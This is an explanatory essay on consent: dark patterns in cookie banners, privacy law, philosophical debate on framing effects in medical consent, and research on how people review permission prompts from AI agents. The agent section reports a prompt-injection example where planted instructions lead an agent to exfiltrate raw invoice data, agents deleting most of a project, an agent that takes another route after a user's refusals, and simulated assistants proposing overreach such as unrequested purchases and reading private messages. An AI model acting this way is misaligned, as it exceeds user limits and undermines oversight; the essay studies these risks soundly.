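The first experiment leaves open whether dark patterns work. Nearly everyone agreed to everything, even on the site with none of the three features, so there was almost no room for an increase. The estimates were also very imprecise. For preselection, the data fit anything from halving the odds of agreeing to multiplying them by more than six. Graßl and colleagues suspect that people agreed out of habit, after years of banners that steer them towards "agree" or offer no real choice. Böhme and Köpsell had blamed licence agreements for a similar habit. Participants may also have had little reason to care about being tracked by a website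 they were reviewing for a few seconds as a paid task.

### Is it better to push people to refuse?

The share of people who agreed was about 41 percentage points lower in the second experiment, but that doesn't show that the banners served people better. The researchers didn't know which participants wanted to be tracked, so they couldn't count how many agreed or refused against their own wishes. Participants in both experiments left about 40% of banners entirely unread. They misremembered 15.3% of their choices in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first. The difference may be because many people in the first experiment always gave the same answer, which is easy to remember, but it hardly suggests that the refusals in the second were more thoughtful.

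We also can't settle the matter by asking people whether they felt in control. In both experiments, people reported slightly more control when one of the options was hidden. The researchers suggest that the words "Manage options" gave them that feeling.

There is still a good argument for making refusal the default. As with deleting files, a mistaken no is easier to correct than a mistaken yes, because a company may pass on someone's data before she notices that she agreed. The default also requires only that the company wait for her to act before treating her as having agreed.

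This argument doesn't support hiding the "agree" button. Hiding it makes the choice harder for a person who wants personalised advertising, just as hiding "reject" does for a person who doesn't, and in both cases the designer does this because of what the person might choose. The argument is also harder to apply to organ donation, where a mistaken refusal can lead to someone else's death.

Graßl and colleagues also argue that the companies that would have to build these banners profit from tracking, so they have good reason to sabotage them. The researchers prefer a setting that people choose once in their browser and that every website must respect.

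### What counts as consent in law

Under European privacy law, leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as consent. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 also requires the organization asking to be able to show that the person consented, keep the request separate from other matters, use plain language, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if the person had to give it to get a service that doesn't need the data.

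The EU's Court of Justice applied the definition to screen layout in *Planet49* (2019). A German company had run an online lottery with a pre-ticked box on the entry page accepting tracking cookies. The Court held that a person who left the tick in place had not consented, because nobody could tell whether she had meant to agree. She might not have read the text or even noticed the box. Dutch families face a similar uncertainty when the register lists "no objection", but there the law treats silence as permission.

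In January 2022 the French data protection authority also announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, because their cookie banners let users accept with one click but required several to refuse.

These rules govern what the asker displays, but they can't make anyone read it. Most people in Graßl and colleagues' first experiment agreed even to the plainest banner, so the researchers conclude that banning dark patterns wouldn't be enough to make cookie consent meaningful.

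Under California's privacy statute, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The statute defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on a person's autonomy or choice, and under the state's regulations the company's intent isn't decisive. So the rule could cover a company that kept whichever prompt got the most yeses, even if no one meant to manipulate users. The regulations also require symmetrical choices. But California relies on consent less than Europe does, because businesses in California can generally sell an adult's data until that person opts out.

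The largest American case on manipulated consent was about subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC relied on a 2010 statute that requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to cancel. The settlement requires a clear button for declining Prime, and the FTC said Amazon could no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement is a strong financial warning to other companies, but because the case ended before a verdict, they have less guidance on exactly which designs are unlawful.

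Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and covers a much narrower set of cases. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI agent that words its approval prompts to get more yeses would often escape the ban, if only because most of the actions it proposes are too minor to do significant harm. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, a developer probably can't rely on good intentions alone, though the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether the ban covers a technique that an optimisation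 process found by itself.

The EU has been trying to reform cookie consent for years. In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation that, as amended by the European Parliament, would have made companies respect a "Do Not Track" setting in the browser. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and in November 2025 it put forward a new one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new proposal would let people refuse with a single click and bar websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal. Websites would eventually have to accept choices made in the browser, with an exception for news media. When the Commission published the proposal, it still needed approval from the Parliament and the member states.

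The six-month wait would deal with repeated requests from a single website but do little about the number of websites that request consent, so the browser setting probably matters more.

### Refusals that change nothing

All of this assumes that refusing has some effect. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that 87% of sites in the US ignored users' opt-out signals, and that 56% in Europe kept tracking people who had rejected cookies. The article gives no source for these figures, and the only person it quotes about them runs Privado, which sells privacy software and benefits if businesses worry about compliance. Without knowing which sites the figures cover or what counted as tracking, we can't treat them as estimates for the web as a whole.

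Both figures rose, from 81% in the US and 52% in Europe, and the article also links this rise to Google's removal of a setting that let businesses stop their analytics data from reaching its advertising network. The timing fits, but this before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as those in the organ-donation studies. If the explanation is right, some websites began ignoring refusals without deciding to, because Google changed its product.

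A fairer banner would have changed only the record of what these users wanted. A similar gap between the recorded choice and what happens can arise when a user withdraws a permission from an AI agent. An agent often acts through a digital key that stays valid for a set time, and ITPro notes that cancelling the permission doesn't always cancel the key. The agent may therefore still be able to do what the user has just forbidden for some hours.

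## Is a yes that depended on the wording still valid?

Suppose a patient signs a consent form after her surgeon tells her that 90% of patients survive the operation, but she would have refused if he had told her that 10% die. Nobody lied to her or threatened her, and by signing she did something to show that she agreed, which European privacy law requires for consent. It still isn't obvious that her yes permits him to operate.

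The philosopher Jason Hanna set out the difficulty in a 2011 paper. It arises from four claims, each of them plausible:

1. A person who agrees to an act under an adequate description waives her right against it.
2. A person who would refuse an act under an adequate description keeps her right against it.
3. "90% survive" and "10% die" are both adequate, and neither is more informative than the other.
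4. This patient agrees under one of these descriptions and would refuse under the other.

Together they imply that she has both waived her right and kept it, so at least one of them has to go.

### Hanna: her answer settles nothing

The second claim relies on what the patient would have said, which often seems to matter even though she didn't in fact refuse. Suppose someone agrees to an operation without knowing that it involves a blood transfusion, which she would refuse on religious grounds. Her yes doesn't permit the transfusion. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (Gelinas 2015) quotes the principle Hanna uses for such cases: consent is insufficiently informed if the person is disposed to refuse under a more informative description. When a fact is missing, the fuller description takes priority. But the survival rate and the death rate are equally informative, so neither description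 takes priority.

Hanna concludes that this patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may operate. He finds it hard to believe that permission could depend on "something as trivial as how the question is asked" (quoted in Director 2024, *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*). He doesn't think more information would help, because she doesn't lack facts.

He also rejects appeals to hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would have agreed to in other circumstances. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient often say that she would have agreed if she had been able to decide. Even in that case, philosophers disagree about how much hypothetical consent justifies. Gelinas notes that Ronald Dworkin and Judith Thomson think it only points to some independent reason for acting, while others give it moral weight of its own. For the patient in Hanna's problem, asking what she would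 have said gives two answers, one for each wording.

Chwang (2016) points out in *Consent's Been Framed* that we can't test a yes by asking what the person would have said if wording had no effect on her, because nobody can tell. He adds that we don't accept hypothetical agreement as an excuse elsewhere. For example, a surgeon who never mentioned the risks can't defend himself by saying that the patient would have agreed anyway.

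On Hanna's view, the surgeon may still be allowed to operate. If the patient's consent is irrelevant, something else has to decide the matter, such as whether the operation is good for her. Director reads Hanna as wanting doctors to choose the wording that leads patients to the medically better option. Hanna also suggests, more tentatively, that consent may not have the power to waive rights that philosophers usually give it.

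The same reasoning seems to make refusals irrelevant too, which is troubling. If a patient refuses surgery after hearing "10% die" but would have agreed under the other wording, the surgeon could apparently operate against her will, provided that it was good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. His refusal isn't autonomous, but under present medical practice doctors still may not strap him to the bed. A refusal can protect someone even when it is badly reasoned, whereas consent has to meet several conditions before it permits anything.

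So someone who accepts most of Hanna's argument could say that a yes that depended on the wording is void, but a no that depended on it still stands. This rule would protect patients from unwanted surgery but leave some with no treatment at all. If the two groups in McNeil and colleagues' cancer experiment were alike, at least 26 of every 82 people who chose surgery after reading survival figures would have chosen radiation under the other wording. Neither their consent to surgery nor their consent to radiation would be valid, because each would depend on the wording.

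### Is a change of answer a defect in itself?

Gelinas denies that consent is invalid merely because the person would have chosen differently under an equivalent wording. He notes that in Hanna's own account, a disposition to refuse matters insofar as it shows that the person is insufficiently informed. On this reading, the yes in the transfusion case is void because the patient didn't know about the blood, and her disposition to refuse is only a sign of that. A patient who would reverse her answer between two equally informative wordings isn't missing a fact, so we would need some other reason to call her yes void.

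A yes that depended on the wording may sometimes be invalid. Gelinas accepts that coercion or manipulation can void consent even when the asker has described the act properly. He also distinguishes what an asker discloses from what the respondent understands. If death figures regularly left people with a poorer understanding than survival figures did, and a surgeon knew this, giving the death figure alone might not adequately describe the operation.

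In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo argues that people do misunderstand such figures. The evidence comes from Mandel's experiments on the disease problem, in one of which 64% of participants said they took a figure such as "400 die" to mean at least 400, and 30% exactly 400. When Mandel added "at least" to the description of the certain programme, 67.7% of people chose inconsistently between the two wordings, but when he added "exactly", 73.3% chose consistently.

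Suppose a patient takes "10 in 100 die" to mean at least 10, and treats every number from 10 to 100 as equally likely. On average, she would expect 55 deaths. If she read "90 in 100 survive" the same way, she would expect 95 survivors, or 5 deaths. Probably few people read numbers this way, and Yeo also considers readers who think the true number is probably close to the stated one. The death figure still tends to mislead them more, because there is more room above 10 than above 90.

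Hanna's third claim is false for patients who read numbers this way. The two wordings tell them different things, and a yes based on either may be defective for the ordinary reason that the patient misunderstands the risk. As a simple remedy, Yeo would have doctors say "exactly 10 die" or give both figures.

But the evidence is disputed. Yeo acknowledges that some researchers failed to replicate Mandel's results, and that participants may have reported whichever reading made their earlier choices look sensible. DeKay also found a framing effect among people who read complete descriptions. Yeo thinks a reasonable suspicion that the wording misleads patients is enough to require an extra word or two. That seems right, but the framing would probably still change some patients' answers even with the extra words.

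### Chwang: framing is like ignorance

Chwang agrees with Hanna that a yes that depended on the wording can be invalid, but thinks doctors can repair it. He compares framing with ignorance. Someone can validly consent to buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, even if she wouldn't have bought it had the seller told her. But bioethicists generally hold that a patient can't validly consent to an operation without knowing its important risks. Chwang tentatively offers two reasons for the difference. Medical decisions usually have higher stakes, so it matters more that patients make them autonomously, and patients can't easily find out for themselves what doctors already know.

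He argues that both reasons also apply to framing. A person who chooses inconsistently chooses less autonomously, just as an ignorant person does. Patients don't usually know about framing effects, but we can expect someone on a medical team to learn about them. So in any setting where ignorance voids consent, framing does too. Neither voids consent in a bicycle shop, so a customer persuaded by "90% of riders are satisfied" has still validly consented to the purchase.

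One weak point in this argument is the claim that responding to wording is inconsistent. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that treating logically equivalent statements alike is a general rule of rational behaviour, and Sher and McKenzie's work gives one reason why it might not be. A patient who takes "90% survive" as a hint that her hospital does well has not contradicted herself. Chwang considers a different defence of such patients, that the words "survival" and "mortality" change what people value, and replies that changing one's values because of a word would be irrational. His reply is good against that defence, but it doesn't cover a patient who reasonably takes the word as evidence.

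Chwang's remedy is to remove the framing effect, so that the patient would give the same answer under the other wording. This differs from the hypothetical consent he rejects, although both depend on what she would say. Hypothetical consent means that she would agree if wording didn't affect her, which could be true even if wording affects her a great deal. But if she would still agree after hearing that 10% die, the choice between these two wordings doesn't affect her answer.

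Chwang doesn't think that giving both figures is enough, because a patient may cling to the one she hears first. Yeo, however, cites evidence against similar order effects. Chwang adds that a pie chart may not be neutral either, since a patient might pay more attention to the red part than the blue part. He suggests explaining framing effects to patients at some length and leaves it to further research to find out which methods work, though Director doubts that any will.

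Chwang's view is harder to apply to a patient whose answer would still change with the wording after she has heard the explanation. He says that *maybe* a good-faith effort is enough, as it may be for people who join a clinical trial believing it will benefit them even though the researchers have told them it won't. If the surgeon has to succeed in removing the effect, this patient can't give valid consent, and Hanna is right about her. If he only has to try, her yes can be valid even though it depends on the wording. The second answer seems better, because the first would deny her treatment she had asked for just because of a weakness many people share. But it makes the validity of her consent depend on whether the surgeon gave her a fair chance to notice the effect, rather than on whether the effect is gone.

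### Director: people often agree for trivial reasons

Director thinks the consent never needed repair. Hanna seems to rely on the principle that consent is void if it depends on an arbitrary influence, and Director gives several counterexamples. People agree to sex partly because of how someone smells. They agree more readily to see their friends when they are in a good mood. A customer orders the salad because the waiter mentioned it, but would have ordered the steak if the waiter had mentioned that instead. It would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to serve the salad for that reason.

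The customer and the partner's smell are weaker comparisons, because the customer is missing a fact about the menu and a person may reasonably care how a partner smells. Mood is a closer comparison because it can change the answer without adding any information about the plan. Most of us would say that a person who accepts an invitation because she is cheerful has still accepted it.

Director then considers a narrower principle, on which consent is void if it depends on something that *ought not* to be relevant to the decision. He objects that competent adults are entitled to be irrational, and that the principle would let others treat them without regard to their consent. But if a patient's consent is void, her surgeon loses permission to operate on her. The principle would let him operate against her will only if it voided refusals as well. Director is still partly right, because a surgeon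 who refuses to perform an operation the patient has asked for also overrules her decision.

According to Director, consent can be valid even if the asker doesn't reveal that he chose the wording for its effect. A furniture seller might truthfully say that 90% of his couches last over five years because he knows this sells more couches than saying 10% don't. The buyer has still consented to the sale. Director holds that consent works the same way in medicine, and that doctors differ only in having a duty to benefit their patients. So a doctor who used framing to get a patient to agree to an operation that was bad for her would have her valid consent but would wrong her by failing in that duty.

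### When doctors choose the words for the patient's good

A nudge is an influence that predictably changes what people choose without removing any of their options. Some philosophers want doctors to nudge patients towards the treatments that are best for them, which might let doctors both respect consent and protect patients' health. Shlomo Cohen, in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), defends nudging under many conditions but concedes that it can improperly exploit people's cognitive weaknesses.

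Chwang reports an argument by Cohen, drawing on Onora O'Neill, that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and that a surgeon who quotes a true survival figure neither coerces nor deceives. Chwang replies that this assumes the conclusion, because other things may also spoil consent. If someone has sex with a drunk person by exploiting that person's agreeable mood, the consent is invalid even without threats or lies. Cohen also argues that the patient actually prefers the operation, while her refusal is only hypothetical. Chwang answers that the same could be said of a patient who never heard the risks.

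According to *Physicians’ framing and recommendations. Are they nudging?* (2018), William Simkulet thinks that framing can be rational persuasion because it can help patients understand their options, and that doctors may even need it to disclose the risks adequately. Yeo says Simkulet holds that every treatment warrants a certain level of fear or hope, so wording that produces the wrong level is misleading. Cohen objects that this sets too high a standard for understanding, since a patient can understand a 10% risk without feeling any particular way about it.

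Reassuring wording can sometimes leave people better informed. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* looks at whether doctors can prevent side effects that patients get because they expect them. It found only one study that measured how wording affects people's risk estimates. People overestimated the risk under both wordings, but by less when the information emphasised those who don't get the side effect. If that result holds up, choosing the positive wording would be kind and would also make the patient's consent slightly better informed.

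Defenders of nudging often argue that doctors can't avoid it. Brooks (2013), in *Should We Nudge Informed Consent?*, says the real question is how best to nudge. Director argues that if every wording manipulates the patient, manipulation can't be a reason to prefer one wording to another, so the doctor should use whichever is best for the patient. One case seems to be a counterexample: a man on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into people, and he bumps his rival out of the door. Director replies that the case shows only that we shouldn't use unavoidable influence to cause harm.

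A surgeon can't describe an operation without influencing the patient, but he can stop his own preference from deciding the direction of that influence. For example, the hospital could describe every treatment in the same format, whether or not its doctors recommend it.

A surgeon who words the choice for the patient's good also has to know what is good for her, which Director defines as the option that best achieves what she wants. That option is easy enough to identify if she mainly wants to live and the operation is clearly her best chance. But when the options are close, as they were in the cancer experiment, it may be hard to tell what she wants. A surgeon who steered a patient towards surgery in that case would partly be deciding for her whether a better chance of living five years was worth a worse chance of living one.

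In *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, Ploug and Holm conclude that three existing positions on nudging fail to protect patients' autonomy, and that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains. People do seem to apply different standards in different settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many accept smoke-free bar laws that are partly meant to make smokers feel stigmatised enough to quit, but would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient for smelling of smoke.

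Clinicians could also ask patients whether they want to be nudged. *Choosing how to decide* proposes that patients at the end of life pick a style of decision-making after a clinician has explained the techniques that come with it. Someone who validly agrees to this would no longer be under undue influence, just as a surgeon doesn't assault a patient who has consented to surgery. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* found that defaults still influence people who have agreed to be nudged, so asking first wouldn't make nudges useless. The clinician still has to choose how to word that first request, though the patient may find the request easier to think about when no particular treatment is at stake.

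Director thinks doctors should disclose their use of framing only if secrecy turns out to damage trust. There is little evidence on whether it does. In an interview study of 21 people, most were relaxed about well-intentioned nudges, but they also said they wouldn't like to realise that someone had led them to a decision without their awareness.

### Does it matter why the asker chose the words?

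Suppose three surgeons, each with a different patient, say that 90% of people survive the operation. One is reading from the hospital's leaflet, one is paid for each operation, and one believes the operation is what his patient would want. All three patients agree, and all three would have refused if they had heard that 10% die. The table shows how each view would treat these three cases.

| | Wording from the leaflet | Wording chosen to get a yes | Wording chosen for her good | What the surgeon has to do |
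|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Consent irrelevant | Consent irrelevant | Consent irrelevant | Justify the operation in another way, such as by its benefit to her |
| Gelinas | Valid if nothing else is wrong | Void if the wording amounts to serious manipulation | Void if the wording amounts to serious manipulation | Describe the operation adequately and avoid manipulating her |
| Chwang | Void until he deals with the effect | Void until he deals with the effect | Void until he deals with the effect | Remove the effect, or perhaps make an honest attempt |
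| Director | Valid | Valid, but he wrongs her if the operation is bad for her | Valid, and he chose well | Find out what she wants and word the choice to suit it |
| Yeo | Doubtful if she misread the figure | Doubtful if she misread the figure | Doubtful if she misread the figure | Say "exactly", or give both figures |

On most of these views, validity depends on what the patient knows and what she would say, which are the same in all three cases, so the surgeon's motive makes no difference. The surgeon who wants the fee may deserve blame, but if his patient's yes is void, so is the yes given to the surgeon who read from the leaflet.

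Good intentions don't guarantee valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose doctor invites him to join a study and who fears his care will suffer if he declines. Bioethicists often consider such consent involuntary, even when the doctor did nothing to cause the fear.

An example in Kiener's *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) also suggests that intention doesn't settle whether consent is valid. Betty has early cervical cancer but feels well, and a racial bias stops her from trusting her black doctor. She believes that white men from her religious community are almost infallible, so the medical team sends a white male nurse from that community to tell her that she should take the evidence seriously and then decide for herself. In one version, she thinks the nurse requires her to consent, and obeys without deliberating. In the other, she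 looks at the evidence, realises she has been stubborn, and consents because of what she has learned. Kiener thinks her consent may be invalid in the first version but is valid in the second. The team had the same intention in both, so the difference lies in how its influence worked on her.

In Kiener's other example, the asker's conduct seems to matter more. Alan says in public that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never volunteered himself. Carl, a researcher with a grudge against him, arranges to appear on the same live television show and asks him in front of the audience to join a trial. Alan agrees, although he knows what Carl is doing. Kiener uses the case to suggest that consent can fail to be voluntary even when the influence is obvious and resistible. He proposes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent if and only if the asker can't justify it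 to the person nudged. On this test, the surgeon's reason could affect validity. A patient might accept "I thought this was what you wanted" as a justification, but would not accept "I am paid for each operation."

The asker's choice of words can also matter regardless of motive, because it can change what share of the yeses depend on the wording. Suppose a surgeon could describe an operation in ten equally informative ways. Half of his patients would agree under nine of them, and the other half under only one. If he picks a description at random, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second agree, so 90% of the yeses come from the first group, who would have agreed under almost any description. If he can tell which description will work on each patient and uses it, everyone agrees, and only half of the yeses come from the first group.

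Even if Director is right that her consent can be valid when he got it by choosing the words in this way, he can't treat it as evidence that she would stand by it under another description. The Court of Justice had a similar worry about the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*.

The same thing happens if a company's software learns which wording is most likely to get a yes from each user. When the wording isn't chosen for its effect, a reluctant person has some chance of hearing a description that brings out her doubts. She loses that chance if the software always finds the wording that gets her to agree.

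## How well do people judge permission requests from AI agents?

Someone using an AI agent may answer dozens of permission requests a day, most of them about harmless steps, while trying to do something else. Unlike a patient deciding about an operation, they may not know which decisions matter.

An AI agent acts by writing instructions, such as a command to delete a folder, which a separate program called a harness carries out. The harness can ask the user to approve an instruction before running it. If she allows it, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the agent, which chooses its next step. If she denies it, the command doesn't run, and the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. One session can involve hundreds of steps.

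*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pattern shared by current approval systems, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. The default is therefore refusal if the user ignores the prompt, unlike on a form with a pre-ticked box.

Designers also have to decide which actions need a prompt. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more selective policy for a system that runs scientific workflows. The agent may read anything and work freely inside the user's project, but it must ask before riskier changes elsewhere. It must also ask before submitting any workflow, even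 if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

### Showing people more of the evidence

Some of the requests that Hossain and colleagues tested are harmful only when combined with earlier steps, as in the earlier example of an agent emailing a supplier a summary of a client list. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. After reading a note with planted instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor.

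Their study tested four interfaces on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. The first section compared the simplest interface with the fullest, and the two in between help show what made the difference. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It left the user to judge whether that broke her restriction.

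| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

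The evidence seems to have improved people's judgement, not just made them warier. In signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, a reviewer forms a noisy impression of how safe each request is and approves everything above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces approvals of both legitimate and unsafe requests. Under this model, if people with the short description had only raised their cut-off until they approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, they would have approved only about 71% of legitimate ones. People who saw the organised evidence approved 85.8% of legitimate requests.

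Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. Organising them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were organised. The analysis was unregistered, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

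Even with the best interface, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the simplest. If every decision took the median time, answering 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes with the organised evidence and 27 with the short description. People also found both fuller interfaces considerably more demanding. They might not accept that effort every working day, even if they would for a 20-minute study.

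### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It gives the figure while explaining approval fatigue, which sets in as users get used to approval prompts. The high rate could mean that people aren't reading the prompts, but most requests from a coding agent are probably fine, so people who read carefully might accept most of them too.

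In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were unsafe. Suppose that only 1 in 100 is unsafe in ordinary use, and that people who see a short description judge each kind of request as they did in the study. They would approve

0.01 × 55.0% + 0.99 × 91.7% = 91.3%

of all requests. So a group that catches nearly half of the unsafe requests would have almost the same approval rate as Anthropic's users. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

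We can learn almost nothing from the overall approval rate about how people treat unsafe requests, because there are so few of them. A user who refused every unsafe request and approved 93.9% of legitimate ones would have the same 93% overall rate as a user who approved every unsafe request and 92.9% of legitimate ones.

The value of a better interface also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Among 10,000 requests, 100 of them unsafe, people would approve 55 unsafe requests with the short description and 24 with the organised evidence. But with the organised evidence they would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and, going by the median times, spend about 47 hours longer on their decisions. For each unsafe approval avoided, that is about 19 extra refusals of legitimate requests and an hour and a half of extra decision time. This would be worthwhile if the unsafe action would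 leak a client list, but not if it would misname a file.

With either interface, about 95% of the requests people refused would be legitimate. A user who keeps finding that she refused harmless requests may reasonably conclude that refusing isn't worth the trouble.

### When a dangerous request is unexpected

These calculations assume that people judge equally well whether unsafe requests are rare or make up half of the total. That is probably wrong, because a long run of harmless prompts is likely to cause habituation. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

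Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

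The unsafe approval rate was therefore about 86%, compared with 55% for Hossain and colleagues' simplest prompt. The rarity of unsafe requests is a plausible explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. The testers were working in an environment set up for the experiment, with no files of their own to lose, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only judged requests. A developer might be more careful with a command that could destroy her own work.

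Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The same page gives a newer approval figure of 97%. The agent may have improved since the earlier figure of 93%, or the prompts that still appear may be different ones, so the rise doesn't show that users have become more careless. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and the 97% covers only the prompts that people still answered.

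Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be right, but users may also reject a safe plan because they want to change one part of it. A plan also gives them more to object to. Someone who approved each step independently 97% of the time would approve every step of a 16-step plan 61% of the time, the same as the approval rate for whole plans.

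Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The experiment is still the best evidence here on how people respond to a rare dangerous request, and it is worth repeating independently.

### How practitioners say they decide

For Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed that they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

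People may misjudge their own attention. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half reading the requests carefully. The sample came from professional contacts and social media, so it may also over-represent people with strong opinions about agents.

About 77% of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. A high approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless about important requests. A user who skims requests to read files but studies requests to delete them will still approve most prompts quickly.

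But this strategy depends on dangerous requests looking dangerous. Some practitioners mainly check the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%). A request to delete 4,000 files may get less scrutiny if its title is "Clean up old exports". Zhong and colleagues' example of a setup script shows that even an exact command can look routine. An asker could avoid scrutiny by making a request look like the ones people skim.

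Practitioners also described approving things because they were in a hurry. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval therefore isn't good evidence of a preference. Some permission systems learn from a user's past answers, so they may start granting requests like the many she approved only because she was tired.

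Refusals can be ambiguous too. An interviewee who was debugging with OpenAI's Codex refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. A user who denies access to a password file may be objecting to that one command or to anything that requires the password, but a "deny" button records the same answer in both cases. If she meant the broader objection, an agent that tries a second command is repeating a request she already refused.

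### When nobody reads the prompt

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 cases of file misuse and counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a setting that allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough about what the action would do. A few cases fell into both groups.

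So in most of these 105 cases, the user never considered the request and therefore didn't misjudge it. A clearer prompt can't help someone who has turned prompts off, though it might have persuaded some people to leave them on. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how often prompts prevent harm, since a user who refuses a bad deletion has little reason to post about it. The user's review also wasn't the most common cause in the reports. Zhong and colleagues identified the model as a cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218, and many reports had several causes.

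### Setting rules in advance

One way to reduce prompt fatigue is to show people fewer prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission designs, found that commercial agents often make users choose between repeated approvals and automated decisions that they can't easily inspect. Another option is a standing rule, which the user sets in advance to allow a whole class of actions, require approval each time, or forbid them.

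*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write their own permission rules. The 113 participants, all from the United States and outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach actions, which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

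One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions, including every action that overreached, to the participant. A third group set four rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

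| | Every action approved by hand | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval by hand (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead under every design.

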